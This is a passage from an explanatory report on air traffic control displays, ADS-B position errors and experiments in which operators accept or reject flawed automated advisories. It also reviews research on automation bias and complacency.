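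A controller who notices that a zone looks odd therefore needs to know what is wrong with it. If they mistake a misplaced zone for one that is only too narrow, they will worry about the safety margin and may add a mile or two to a course that leads to a collision.

Bijsterbosch reports that in-trail errors at long distances were harder to see than off-track errors at short ones. The two cases differ in distance as well as kind of error, so the comparison doesn't show that in-trail errors are generally harder to see.

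A turn by B can help the operator diagnose the fault. If B's data are a minute old, the velocity is old too, so the tip of the zone will stay at the old heading for a minute after the radar symbol has turned. If the position is wrong but the velocity is current, the tip will move at once. But the operator has to wait for this clue, and B may not turn.

### How large ADS-B errors are in practice

Bijsterbosch used an error of 7.5 miles because he considered it realistic and needed an error that people could see. He cited five field studies and described errors of up to that size as frequent, but his summary of their results does not support this. Only the study from London contained an error of several miles. Of the other four, one found a root-mean-square error of 254 metres (a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight), one found errors below 926 metres in 95% of cases, one gave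 a range of 33 to 300 metres, and one had no figure for accuracy.

That study, *ADS-B* (Syd Ali, Majumdar and colleagues, 2013), compared the positions ground stations received on 10 January 2011 with the GPS positions British Airways aircraft recorded on board. Of 26 aircraft, only nine had data good enough to analyse. Eight of these had root-mean-square errors between 31 and 553 metres. The ninth was wrong by 14,287 metres, or 7.7 nautical miles. The 7.5-mile figure seems to come mainly from this one aircraft, which is weak evidence that such errors are frequent.

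It is also doubtful that the aircraft had the kind of error the geometry above assumes. Bijsterbosch names congestion on the radio frequency, which ADS-B shares with other aviation equipment, as a main cause of poor ADS-B performance. Lost messages could leave an old position on the screen, behind the aircraft's true position. But the reports from this aircraft arrived once a second on average, the best rate of the nine. Their mean delay was 1.7 seconds, in which an aircraft at 450 knots covers about 0.2 miles. At that speed, the data would have to be a minute old for the displayed position to be 7.5 miles behind. Syd Ali and colleagues give the size of the error but not its direction, and they were still investigating the cause with British Airways when they published.

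The aircraft's own quality code did not indicate the error. It averaged 7 on the older scale of 0 to 9, which means the position should be within about 185 metres, but the real error was 77 times as large. Two other aircraft, with errors of 476 and 553 metres, also broadcast a 7. The codes therefore overstated the accuracy of the positions for three of the nine aircraft, even without spoofing. The comparison used each aircraft's own GPS record, so it could not have revealed an error in the GPS position itself.

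Other researchers were more impressed with ADS-B. In *Study of ADS-B data evaluation*, Zhang, Liu and Zhu (2011) concluded that ADS-B performed better than radar, although they analysed only three flights. The UK's civil aviation regulator, the CAA (2020), used recorded positions from aircraft transponders to check radar-based flight tracks at Gatwick.

Verbraak, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017) made a much larger comparison in *Large-Scale ADS-B Data and Signal Quality Analysis*. They used an antenna in Delft to record nearly 24,000 flights over five days in January 2016, and compared the positions with radar tracks from Maastricht. For 95% of the flights they analysed, the root-mean-square error was below 472 metres, about a quarter of a nautical mile. An error of that size would rotate a conflict zone 40 miles away by less than half a degree. It would be invisible on the diagram and would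 hardly matter for a separation of 5 miles.

The error across the track was far smaller, below 52 metres for 95% of flights. Most of the remaining error lay along the track, which is consistent with in-trail errors being the usual kind. Some of it may come from the comparison itself, because if the two systems' clocks differ by one second, an aircraft at 450 knots will seem to be about 230 metres ahead or behind, even if both positions are perfect.

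Verbraak and colleagues left one aircraft out of the accuracy figures. On more than 20 flights it had broadcast positions stuck on the prime meridian, while radar showed it following a normal route elsewhere. Excluding it makes sense when measuring the accuracy of working equipment, but controllers still have to deal with such aircraft. The 472-metre figure applies only to working equipment and doesn't measure how often equipment fails.

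Both studies also predate the widespread satellite interference in the Boeing data. That interference makes large errors a realistic concern, but a lag along the track is only one form they can take. A spoofed receiver may place the aircraft to any side of its track. It may also compute a false velocity, in which case the tip of the conflict zone moves and the zone's direction changes.

### Displays that help operators find a faulty sensor

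The solution space diagram is an ecological interface, a type of display that shows the physical limits and relations governing a system along with its separate readings. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed the approach in 1992 for process control, where operators run plants such as power stations and refineries. Designers describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws and processes that achieve it, down to individual pumps and sensors. They then try to make the links between levels visible. An operator can follow a link down to see how the plant performs a function, or up to see what a component is for.

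An ecological display could expose a bad sensor. For example, if water flows into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 6, the tank should gain 4 litres a second. If the level sensor freezes, the tank seems to gain nothing. A conventional display shows the operator three plausible numbers, while an ecological display draws them as parts of one balance, so the operator can see that the balance does not hold.

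Several experiments have tested whether such links help. In *Putting It All Together*, Burns (2000) compared three ecological displays in a simulated conventional power station, which Bijsterbosch says had 402 variables. One display showed related items close together on the screen, one showed them close together in time, and one did both. The third, most integrated display gave the best diagnosis but not the fastest detection. According to Bijsterbosch, closeness in space alone made detection quicker, and adding closeness in time improved diagnosis.

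This is plausible because an operator can detect a fault when one odd reading stands out, but has to compare that reading with everything it should agree with to diagnose the fault. A designer who measured only how quickly people noticed a fault might therefore choose the wrong display for a controller, who has to know whether the advice or the symbol is wrong before acting. All three of Burns's displays were ecological, so the experiment can't show how they would compare with a conventional one.

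Ham and Yoon tested the links more directly in 2001, in an experiment that Bijsterbosch describes. Operators controlled the secondary cooling system of a simulated nuclear power station, using one of three displays. The first showed the components and the processes they carried out. The second added information about the underlying physical laws, and the third also showed the links between the levels. The physical information made operators more efficient, particularly in demanding situations, and showing the links improved their performance significantly further. Because the second and third displays differed only in the links, the further gain is good evidence that the links are useful.

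Neither experiment closely resembles a controller's task. A power station usually changes more slowly than air traffic, and its operators did not have to answer an advisory within half a minute. According to Bijsterbosch, a larger project by Jamieson tested professional operators on a simulated petrochemical process and found that they worked faster and made more accurate diagnoses with ecological displays, so the benefits are less likely to be confined to students in a laboratory. But finding a fault in a plant with working sensors is easier than finding that a sensor is wrong, because a faulty sensor makes the evidence itself unreliable.

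### The number of instruments

The tank example also shows how an ecological display might fail. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter, so the software calculates the outflow from the inflow and level readings. If the level sensor freezes, the level seems constant, and the software calculates an outflow of 10 litres a second, equal to the inflow. This outflow is false, but the operator sees no mismatch because the software calculated it to make the readings balance.

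In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to compare an ecological display with a conventional one that showed the measured values on a diagram of the plant. The ecological display seemed to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied the higher-level information. When the software had to derive that information from measurements made elsewhere in the plant, people still detected faults and reasoned usefully about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither display was better.

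Reising and Penelope Sanderson followed this up in a 2004 paper, comparing ecological and conventional displays, each with a full and a minimal set of instruments. Diagnosis was best with the ecological display and full instrumentation, but it worsened more with that display than with the conventional one when the researchers removed instruments. With the minimal set, the ecological display did slightly worse than the conventional one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

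A better display can't make up for a missing measurement. It can even make the problem worse, because a calculated value looks just like a measured one unless the designer marks the difference. An operator who sees a complete and consistent picture needs to know which parts of it the software filled in.

### Whether a clear picture makes bad data convincing

Critics and supporters of ecological interfaces have long argued about faulty sensors. Vicente and others raised the concern that the display makes the state of the system so easy to see that operators mistake the picture for the system itself. A conflict zone has sharp edges, and nothing about it suggests that its position may be off by 7.5 miles. Operators who see a bare number at least know they have to interpret it.

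Supporters answer that the same clarity makes a fault easier to find. If a display shows several relations that should all hold, a bad sensor will break some and leave others intact. The operator can then use the intact ones to work out where the fault is.

St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested how well people could use an ecological display when the data were poor. Participants ran DURESS III, a simulation in which operators control the flow and heating of water through two reservoirs, while the researchers gradually increased the noise in some of the basic sensors. The group with the ecological display reached its targets significantly faster than the group without it at every level of noise. Its advantage did not shrink as the data got worse, which suggests that such displays do not simply make people believe whatever they see.

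However, noise is easier to notice than a steady error. If B's reported position jumped about by a mile to either side of the truth, its conflict zone would tremble by about 1.4 degrees each way at 40 miles. The controller would see from the trembling that the data were poor, and the zone's average position would still be right. A steady lag of 7.5 miles instead produces a steady zone in the wrong place. Reaching a target quickly also doesn't show that an operator has realised a sensor is wrong, since the operator can keep correcting the process without asking why it drifts.

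These experiments refute the claim that ecological displays make people helpless when sensors fail. A display may still mislead people when it has no second measurement to contradict the bad one, and Reising's results support this. The solution space diagram is close to that case. Each conflict zone depends on data from one aircraft's ADS-B transmitter, and the controller has to compare it with the radar position by eye.

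To make the comparison easier, a designer could add a thin line from the tip of each zone, parallel to the line between the two radar symbols. This line should run down the middle of the wedge. In the example, it would lie 10.6 degrees from the middle and outside the wedge, which is much easier to see than a slight angle between two lines in different places. The Delft researchers chose instead to highlight the aircraft that belongs to a zone and the zone that belongs to an aircraft.

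Control engineers would automate the search for faults instead of leaving it to the operator. Their methods compare each measurement with a mathematical model of the system and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. Bijsterbosch gives the usual reply that a model covers only the failures its designers foresaw, and that people can reason about the others. The *Royal Majesty*'s silent alarm is a good example of his point.

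For this fault, though, the engineers have the better argument. A computer can almost instantly subtract one position from another for every aircraft on every update, while a person checks one zone at a time and can't see a swing of 4 degrees. Since the errors of healthy aircraft in the Dutch data were mostly below a quarter of a mile, an alarm set at a difference of 2 miles would probably seldom sound, and it would catch a lag of 7.5 miles at any range. A person or another source would still have to determine which position was wrong.

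The software has to compare the radar and ADS-B positions before fusion merges them. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes fusion processors that can take in both, so they could report a disagreement. If they only blend the positions, the controller will see one symbol and a conflict zone that fits it, even when the two sources disagree.

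## Accepting or rejecting advice built on a false position

Noticing a mismatch helps only if the operator then makes the right decision. Borst, Bijsterbosch, van Paassen and Mulder (2017) tested both steps in one experiment at Delft University of Technology. Participants had half a minute to accept or reject each piece of advice, some of which was based on a false ADS-B position. A better display helped them work out what was wrong, but had no clear effect on whether they accepted or rejected the advice.

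### The experiment

Nine master's students, four doctoral students and three professors took part. None had worked as a controller, but all knew the solution space diagram from courses and earlier experiments.

Each participant supervised a simulated sector with about 11 aircraft, all at the same altitude. From time to time, a box displayed an advisory to resolve a conflict or send an aircraft to its exit point. The participant inspected the diagram, rated their agreement on a slider from 0 to 100, and pressed "accept" or "reject". If they pressed neither within 30 seconds, the system carried out the advice, an arrangement known as management by exception. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so the traffic advanced by 90 seconds in that time.

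As in the earlier example, radar determined where the symbols appeared, and ADS-B determined where the conflict zones appeared. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's ADS-B position lagged by 7.5 miles. Each run had four advisories, and in the runs with a fault, three of them were wrong. Typically, the wrong advice sent an aircraft through a false gap between two others. The researchers scripted the advisories so that all participants would receive the same ones at the same times, but told participants that a computer was generating them.

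The participants knew that in-trail and off-track errors could occur, and two of their ten training runs had included a fault. They did not know how many aircraft would have an error or which kind. They were still better prepared than most working controllers, who have no particular reason to expect a fault in any given three-minute period.

Everyone completed four measured runs, two in simple traffic and two in complex traffic, with a fault in one run of each pair. The routes crossed near the centre of the sector in simple traffic, while in complex traffic the crossing points were scattered and each aircraft had less free space on its diagram. Three further runs without advisories made the faults seem rarer.

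Eight participants used the ordinary diagram. The other eight could also click on a conflict zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or hover over an aircraft to highlight its zone. These links removed the work of matching zones to aircraft, but participants still had to spot the fault themselves by seeing that the zone opened in the wrong direction.

### Diagnosis and decisions

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues expected the links to improve diagnosis and decisions, speed up responses, and reduce how many diagrams people opened and how many commands they gave. The table shows their results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

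| Measure | Effect of the links | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Better in complex traffic (H(1) = 4.01, p = 0.046) | Applies only to runs with a fault |
| Correct acceptances and rejections | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Agreement with the advice | No overall effect, but lower ratings in simple traffic (interaction F(1,14) = 5.643, p = 0.032) | Lower ratings (F(1,14) = 7.017, p = 0.019) |
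| Response time | Longer in simple traffic with a fault (H(1) = 3.982, p = 0.046) | Clear difference only between simple traffic without a fault and complex traffic with one |
| Diagrams opened | More in simple traffic with a fault (H(1) = 4.431, p = 0.035) | No clear difference |
| Workload | No effect | Higher (F(1,14) = 19.327, p < 0.05) |

The researchers measured diagnosis by asking participants to think aloud. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the person identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its ADS-B position lagged behind the radar. With eight people in each group and so many measures, a p-value of 0.046 is modest evidence. Bijsterbosch's thesis on the experiment, written two years earlier, makes the result more believable. It describes two rounds of runs, while the later paper describes one, and it reports a significant benefit in both simple traffic (p = 0.027)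 and complex traffic (p = 0.022). According to the thesis, people in both groups could tell that something was wrong, but those with the links were better at finding the aircraft responsible, which is the part of the job the links were meant to make easier.

The lower ratings and higher workload in the fault runs may reflect the extra manual commands those runs required, and not any sense among participants that a sensor was faulty. A participant needed at least two manual commands to deal with each wrong advisory, so a run with a fault required at least six commands, compared with two in a run without one. The extra commands alone would raise the workload of a participant who never suspected a sensor.

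The ratings have a similar problem. Fault runs contained three conflict resolutions and one exit instruction, while the other runs contained two of each. According to the thesis, it was hard to script faulty advice that looked safe on the diagram for a full 30 seconds, and some of it went against the usual rules of the air. Participants may therefore have disliked the manoeuvre itself.

The decisions themselves were poor. These are Bijsterbosch's counts of wrong advisories that participants accepted:

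| Group | Simple traffic | Complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 17 of 24 (71%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| With links | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Overall, participants accepted 70% of the wrong advice and 89% of the valid advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. The group with links accepted 60% of the wrong advice, against 79% in the other group. A gap that large would matter in a control room, but the participants were so few and differed so much that the researchers could not rule out chance. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the links improve decisions, but it does show that they are far from enough, since the people who had them still accepted most of the wrong advice.

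### Pressing "accept" to take control

The gap between diagnosis and decision came partly from the simulator's rules. Participants could not steer an aircraft until it received an advisory. After that they could steer it freely, whether they had accepted the advice, rejected it or let the time run out, so pressing either "accept" or "reject" was a quick way to gain control of the aircraft.

Ten of the sixteen participants began opening diagrams as soon as a run started, looked for conflicts ahead and planned their own solutions. When an advisory arrived, they pressed a button and then worked around the advice by hand. The "accept" button was above "reject", and Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues suspect that this more convenient position led people to accept more often. No participant let an advisory expire.

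Accepting wrong advice also had little consequence for participants who replaced it at once. They needed one command to correct the heading and another to send the aircraft to its exit, the same as after a rejection. In a real sector the consequences could be much greater, because the pilot might already be turning when the correction arrived.

Other participants accepted wrong advice because they misunderstood the fault. They saw that a conflict zone looked odd but thought an off-track error had affected only its width. They therefore judged the advice inefficient, with a larger or smaller margin than necessary, but not unsafe. They accepted it, then adjusted the aircraft's course to improve on it. The zone was actually in the wrong place, so they soon had to give more commands.

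Thinking the advice needs only small changes is a more worrying mistake than pressing "accept" to gain control. A participant who means to replace the advice will at least look for another solution, while one who thinks it needs only small changes will keep the dangerous plan and adjust the details. The second participant has also explained away a real sign of the fault, so they may be less likely to check again.

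Rejections were hard to interpret too. Bijsterbosch saw participants reject valid advice and then give almost the same instruction by hand. Others wanted a larger margin, or knew the rules of the air and preferred a solution that followed them. Together the two groups gave 349 manual commands when 256 would have been enough. The excess was about 55% in runs without a fault and about 20% in runs with one, so much of the extra steering was not caused by bad data.

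All this steering left less time for checking. When a new advisory arrived while a participant was busy with another aircraft, they usually finished that job first, even though the 30 seconds had already started.

The number of wrong acceptances therefore overstates how many people the false position deceived. In complex traffic, the group with links often diagnosed the fault correctly and still accepted two-thirds of the wrong advice. But some acceptances did come from people who were deceived, such as the participants who blamed an off-track error.

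### The participants who rejected most of the faulty advice

Three people rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advisories. Two of them, participants 9 and 15, had the links and mainly clicked on zones to see which aircraft lit up, while most of their group hovered over aircraft to see which zone lit up.

Clicking on a zone is quicker than hovering over aircraft because it starts from the advice. If an advisory points into a gap between two conflict zones, only the aircraft that produce those zones can make the gap false, and two clicks will identify them. The participant can then check whether each zone opens towards its aircraft. A participant who starts by hovering may have to try up to ten aircraft, most of them unrelated to the gap. Where zones overlap, a click may highlight several aircraft, and hovering over each of them will show which zone it produces.

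The researchers deliberately did not teach this method, and only three participants discovered it. The software may have discouraged some people. According to Bijsterbosch, if a participant had another aircraft's diagram open when an advisory arrived, clicks still applied to that aircraft until the participant selected the one in the advisory. Three of the eight people with links did not click on a zone in any measured run.

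Clicking first makes sense, but two successful people are little evidence that controllers should learn to do it. Participant 12 also discovered the method but was not among those who rejected most of the wrong advice, and Participant 2 rejected nearly all of it without any links. Careful people may be more likely both to find an efficient method and to reject bad advice, in which case teaching the method to everyone else would achieve less than these results suggest.

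All three successful participants were among the ten who tried to take control. Participant 3, who instead followed the procedure the researchers had intended, accepted every wrong advisory. So the desire for control did not prevent good judgement, and it may have helped. People who have already planned their own solution can compare the advice with it, instead of having to start their analysis when the advisory appears and the time limit begins.

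### A display that offers alternatives

In simple traffic with a fault, the group with the links opened more diagrams and took longer to respond, although Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues had expected the links to make checking faster. The researchers think the links showed people more ways to solve a conflict than the one in the advisory. The group with the links gave more commands that changed only speed (39, compared with 24 in the other group) and fewer that changed heading.

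Some participants became frustrated because they could not solve a conflict by moving an aircraft that was still locked. Instead, they steered the aircraft they could control into the conflict zones of distant traffic for a while, intending to deal with the new conflict later. This created extra work that neither the advice nor the fault required.

The researchers describe the result as a dilemma. An operator needs to see the limits behind a piece of advice to judge it, but a display that shows those limits also shows every other solution that satisfies them. A controller who sees only "heading 360" can follow it or refuse it, but if the display shows that 340, 020 and a lower speed would also work, the controller may reject 360 in favor of one of those even when 360 is safe.

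The argument is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The group with links gave lower agreement ratings in simple traffic whether or not there was a fault, which fits the argument. This group may have liked the advice less, but it rejected valid advice about as often as the other group did (nine of 80 advisories against eight, by the thesis counts). It also gave slightly fewer manual commands in total (167 against 182, not a significant difference). Some of the struggle for control probably came from the locked aircraft, which would have annoyed people with any display.

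Accepting bad advice can do more harm than rejecting good advice. Replacing one safe heading with another wastes some time and perhaps a little fuel, while accepting a heading based on a false position may cause a collision. For advice on separation, a display that exposes bad advice is therefore worth using even if it leads controllers to reject some good advice, as long as they have time for the extra work.

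### Advice in the controller's own style

A designer could try to reduce the disagreement by making the system solve conflicts as the individual controller would. Researchers call this match strategic conformance. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment on it with 16 professional controllers.

In the experiment described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), each controller first solved the same conflict four times by hand without knowing it was a repeat. The researchers later presented it again with an advisory, supposedly from a computer. The advisory was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's, which was different but also safe. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

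TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that professionals rejected 61 of 256 pieces of advice (23.8%) that came from their own past decisions. In the fault experiment, the students and staff rejected 30% of the advice that would have led to a loss of separation. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the people and tasks were different, but a rejection by itself is clearly poor evidence that someone has noticed a fault.

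*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up study by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined why controllers might reject their own solutions. Five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees again solved one conflict four times. Seven always sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. Far fewer were consistent about which aircraft they turned and in which direction. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach but differ in the details from what they would choose that day.

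To test whether controllers were biased against computers, the researchers also told the experienced group that some advice came from a human controller and the rest from automation. The group accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two people said they had accepted advice without agreeing with it. One commented that there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions, which was reasonable because the instructions said the advice would always solve the conflict.

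The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style, a difference that was not significant. They also tried two versions of the solution space diagram, one showing the blocked headings only at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing complete conflict zones for every speed. They found the advice easier to understand with the complete zones but did not accept it more often. With the complete zones, they also tended to use more speed commands (p = 0.072), as the Delft group with links did, although three people accounted for most of the difference. Both experiments suggest that a fuller display changes the solutions people think of, but not that it makes them more willing to follow advice.

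Machine learning could in principle make personal advice practical. In a later project, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested personal advice with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The advice followed the individual's own preferences, those of the group, or a mathematical optimum that ignored both. Each controller had first solved 36 conflicts by hand, but this was too little data to train reliable individual models, so the researchers had to build the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

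Controllers in this experiment could do more than accept or reject the advice. They could keep the advised turn but alter it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its height instead. The Swedish group could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Unlike participants in the Delft experiment, controllers who wanted a small change did not have to record it as full agreement.

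The type of advice affected both acceptance and agreement. The target separation distance was particularly important for the optimised advice, and controllers responded better when it was close to their preferred margin.

That preference offers little protection against a false position, because the software calculates the margin from the same faulty data. In the earlier example of a 7.5-mile lag, the heading that led to a collision appeared to leave 7.5 miles between the aircraft, so it would have appealed to a controller who likes to keep seven or eight miles.

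None of these experiments on personal style gave controllers faulty data, so they tested how to make advice acceptable but not how to get people to accept only valid advice. Westin warns that a system in the operator's own style can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system start with advice in the controller's own style and move gradually towards better solutions as controllers come to trust it. This might help a reliable system through its first months, when people would otherwise ignore it, but it would also help a system with a bad sensor.

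Personalised advice could make faults easier or harder to detect. If controllers no longer disagreed with advice over matters of taste, an odd recommendation might stand out more. But advice built on a false position need not look odd. If the system puts aircraft B 7.5 miles behind its true position, it will recommend whatever the controller would normally do with an aircraft there. The manoeuvre will look familiar, so the controller will have one less reason to compare the conflict zone with the radar symbol. A steady lag seems more likely to become harder to detect than easier. Designers who want to personalise advice should therefore first add the automatic check of ADS-B against radar, and withhold any advice that depends on a position that fails the check.

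## Why operators who check still follow wrong advice

Acceptance was an ambiguous measure in the Delft experiment because pressing "accept" was also a quick way to take control of an aircraft. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several experiments in which following wrong advice brought no such advantage. They also recorded every reading that participants opened before deciding, which showed how participants had checked the advice.

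Operators can end up following wrong advice in three ways. Suppose a tool advises turning aircraft A north, but the radar shows that aircraft B is not at the position the tool used. One controller may accept the advice without looking at the radar. Another may check A's height and speed but not B's position, the one reading that would show the advice is wrong. A third may look at B's symbol and still accept the advice, because they did not take in the position or found the tool more believable, so a reminder to check would not help them.

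Psychologists use "complacency" to mean monitoring or checking automation too little. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, because someone who doesn't check is relying on the advice instead of the evidence.

### A life-support system with an imperfect aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally regulated oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the matching repair order. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed red, and the student had to control the system by hand until the right repair was complete.

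Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault as soon as the alarm came on. For 14 it did nothing more, for another 14 it also listed the actions to take, and for the rest it carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, and only for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, and the hardest also required trial adjustments to the system. Meanwhile, the students had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

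All the students had passed a test on diagnosing the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for people who had to rely on them.

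Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. The table compares this result with those of a second experiment by the same team and an earlier one by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. All three experiments used versions of the same simulation.

| Experiment | Students who received a wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Share of these who had opened every reading needed to refute it |
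|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 61% (11 students) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 45% (5 students) |

The share who followed the advice varies so much that none of these figures is a general rate of automation bias. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives a range of 20% to 75% for the group's earlier experiments. The figure in the last row is low partly because half of those 88 students had already seen the aid make a mistake. The counts also combine students who opened no readings with those who opened some, so they can't show how many students didn't check at all.

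These students had an easier task than an operator with a faulty sensor, because the readings were right and plainly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

### Looking without noticing

In the first experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who followed the diagnosis spent no longer than usual, which may mean that nothing on the screen surprised them.

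To find out what such students had taken in, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. Of the 11 students who had followed the aid, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. Only one student described the contradictory readings accurately, but he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid.

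The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode but still acted as if the system were in a different mode.

The evidence has some gaps. Students who could not recall a reading may still have perceived it at the time, and a student who had forgotten the nitrogen flow might have worked out an answer from the aid's diagnosis. All but four of the 77 students who caught the error could recall every reading they had checked, but noticing a contradiction gives people a reason to remember it. Students may also have looked longer because they had already noticed the problem. And the finding about recall rests on five people. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that few students weighed the evidence and deliberately chose the aid over it.

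The students with an aid may have done so much worse on this fault because their task was different. A student without an aid has to work out a diagnosis from the readings, so the nitrogen flow determines what to do next. With an aid, the student only has to confirm the answer given, and a glance can feel like enough. If this is right, it might help to have operators record their own judgment before they see the advice. A controller, for instance, could mark where B will be in five minutes. None of these experiments tested this step, and it would take time that a controller may not have.

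### Repeated success and the effort of checking

A reliable aid could make people careless. Correct advice raises trust, so they check less. Most of the advice they don't check turns out to be fine, which encourages them to check even less.

The experiments give this account only partial support. In the first, students opened fewer readings as the session went on, but the ones they stopped opening were useful rather than essential. They kept opening about 93.5% of the essential readings, with no significant decline. In the second, students also showed no significant decline in checking essential readings over two hours. Five of the 44 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, compared with six of the 44 who had seen only five correct ones.

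Over a few hours, repetition seems to have made the students more efficient rather than more careless. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years. A count of opened readings would also not show any decline in how carefully people looked at them.

The effort a check required had a clearer effect. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to make trial adjustments. Students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped the most steps on the faults that required adjustments. They usually opened the readings but left out the adjustments. They also took 20.9 seconds on average to send a repair order, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups with an aid, although all three groups received the same diagnoses.

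Yet this group was no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis (five of 14 students, compared with six and seven in the other two groups). Other researchers have found that wrong advice does more harm when the aid does more of the task. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. They made worse decisions when the aid gave the wrong location than when they had no aid, and worse still when it also recommended a response. Pilots followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. With only 14 students in each group, the life-support experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

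### Training with deliberate failures

An automated aid can miss a fault, or it can report a fault but give the wrong diagnosis. Operators guard against missed faults by watching the system while the aid reports no fault, and against wrong diagnoses by checking what the aid reports.

Bahner and colleagues tested whether practice with an aid that missed faults would protect people against both. They told all the students that the aid might fail. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. Of the first 14 faults in the main session, it missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and diagnosed the rest correctly.

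| Measure | Told that the aid might fail | Also experienced missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Training that included missed faults worked well against them. Students without that training learned almost as much from their first real missed fault, since the difference between the groups had nearly vanished by the second. But what students learned about missed faults did not carry over to diagnoses. When the aid reported a fault, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. Every student had worked through at least two missed faults before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, yet 74% still followed it.

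Bahner and colleagues report that a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern. Students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid gave no alarm. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity, meaning that they trusted the aid's alarms and its diagnoses to different degrees. A controller who has practised only with conflicts the software missed may therefore scan the radar well between advisories and still accept a bad one.

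In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the aid fail once made students less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. For half of the 88 students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20.5%) who had not seen the aid fail. In the two groups that worked for two hours, the early failure raised the share of essential readings that students opened from 92.0% to 97.4%. The extra checking lasted for the rest of the session, even as students' trust in the aid partly recovered.

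Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) appears to contradict this. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices show it. Whether this is a real contradiction depends largely on what "prevent" means. The researchers had warned every student in these experiments, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis, so instructions alone are clearly weak. Experience of the right kind of failure reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it. The experiments did not test whether the benefit lasts for months, which a training department would need to know.

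### Air France 447

A flight director gives a pilot continuous advice on how to steer, using a pair of bars on the main display. If the horizontal bar moves above the aircraft symbol, the pilot should raise the nose until the two meet. The bars may have contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that went down in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

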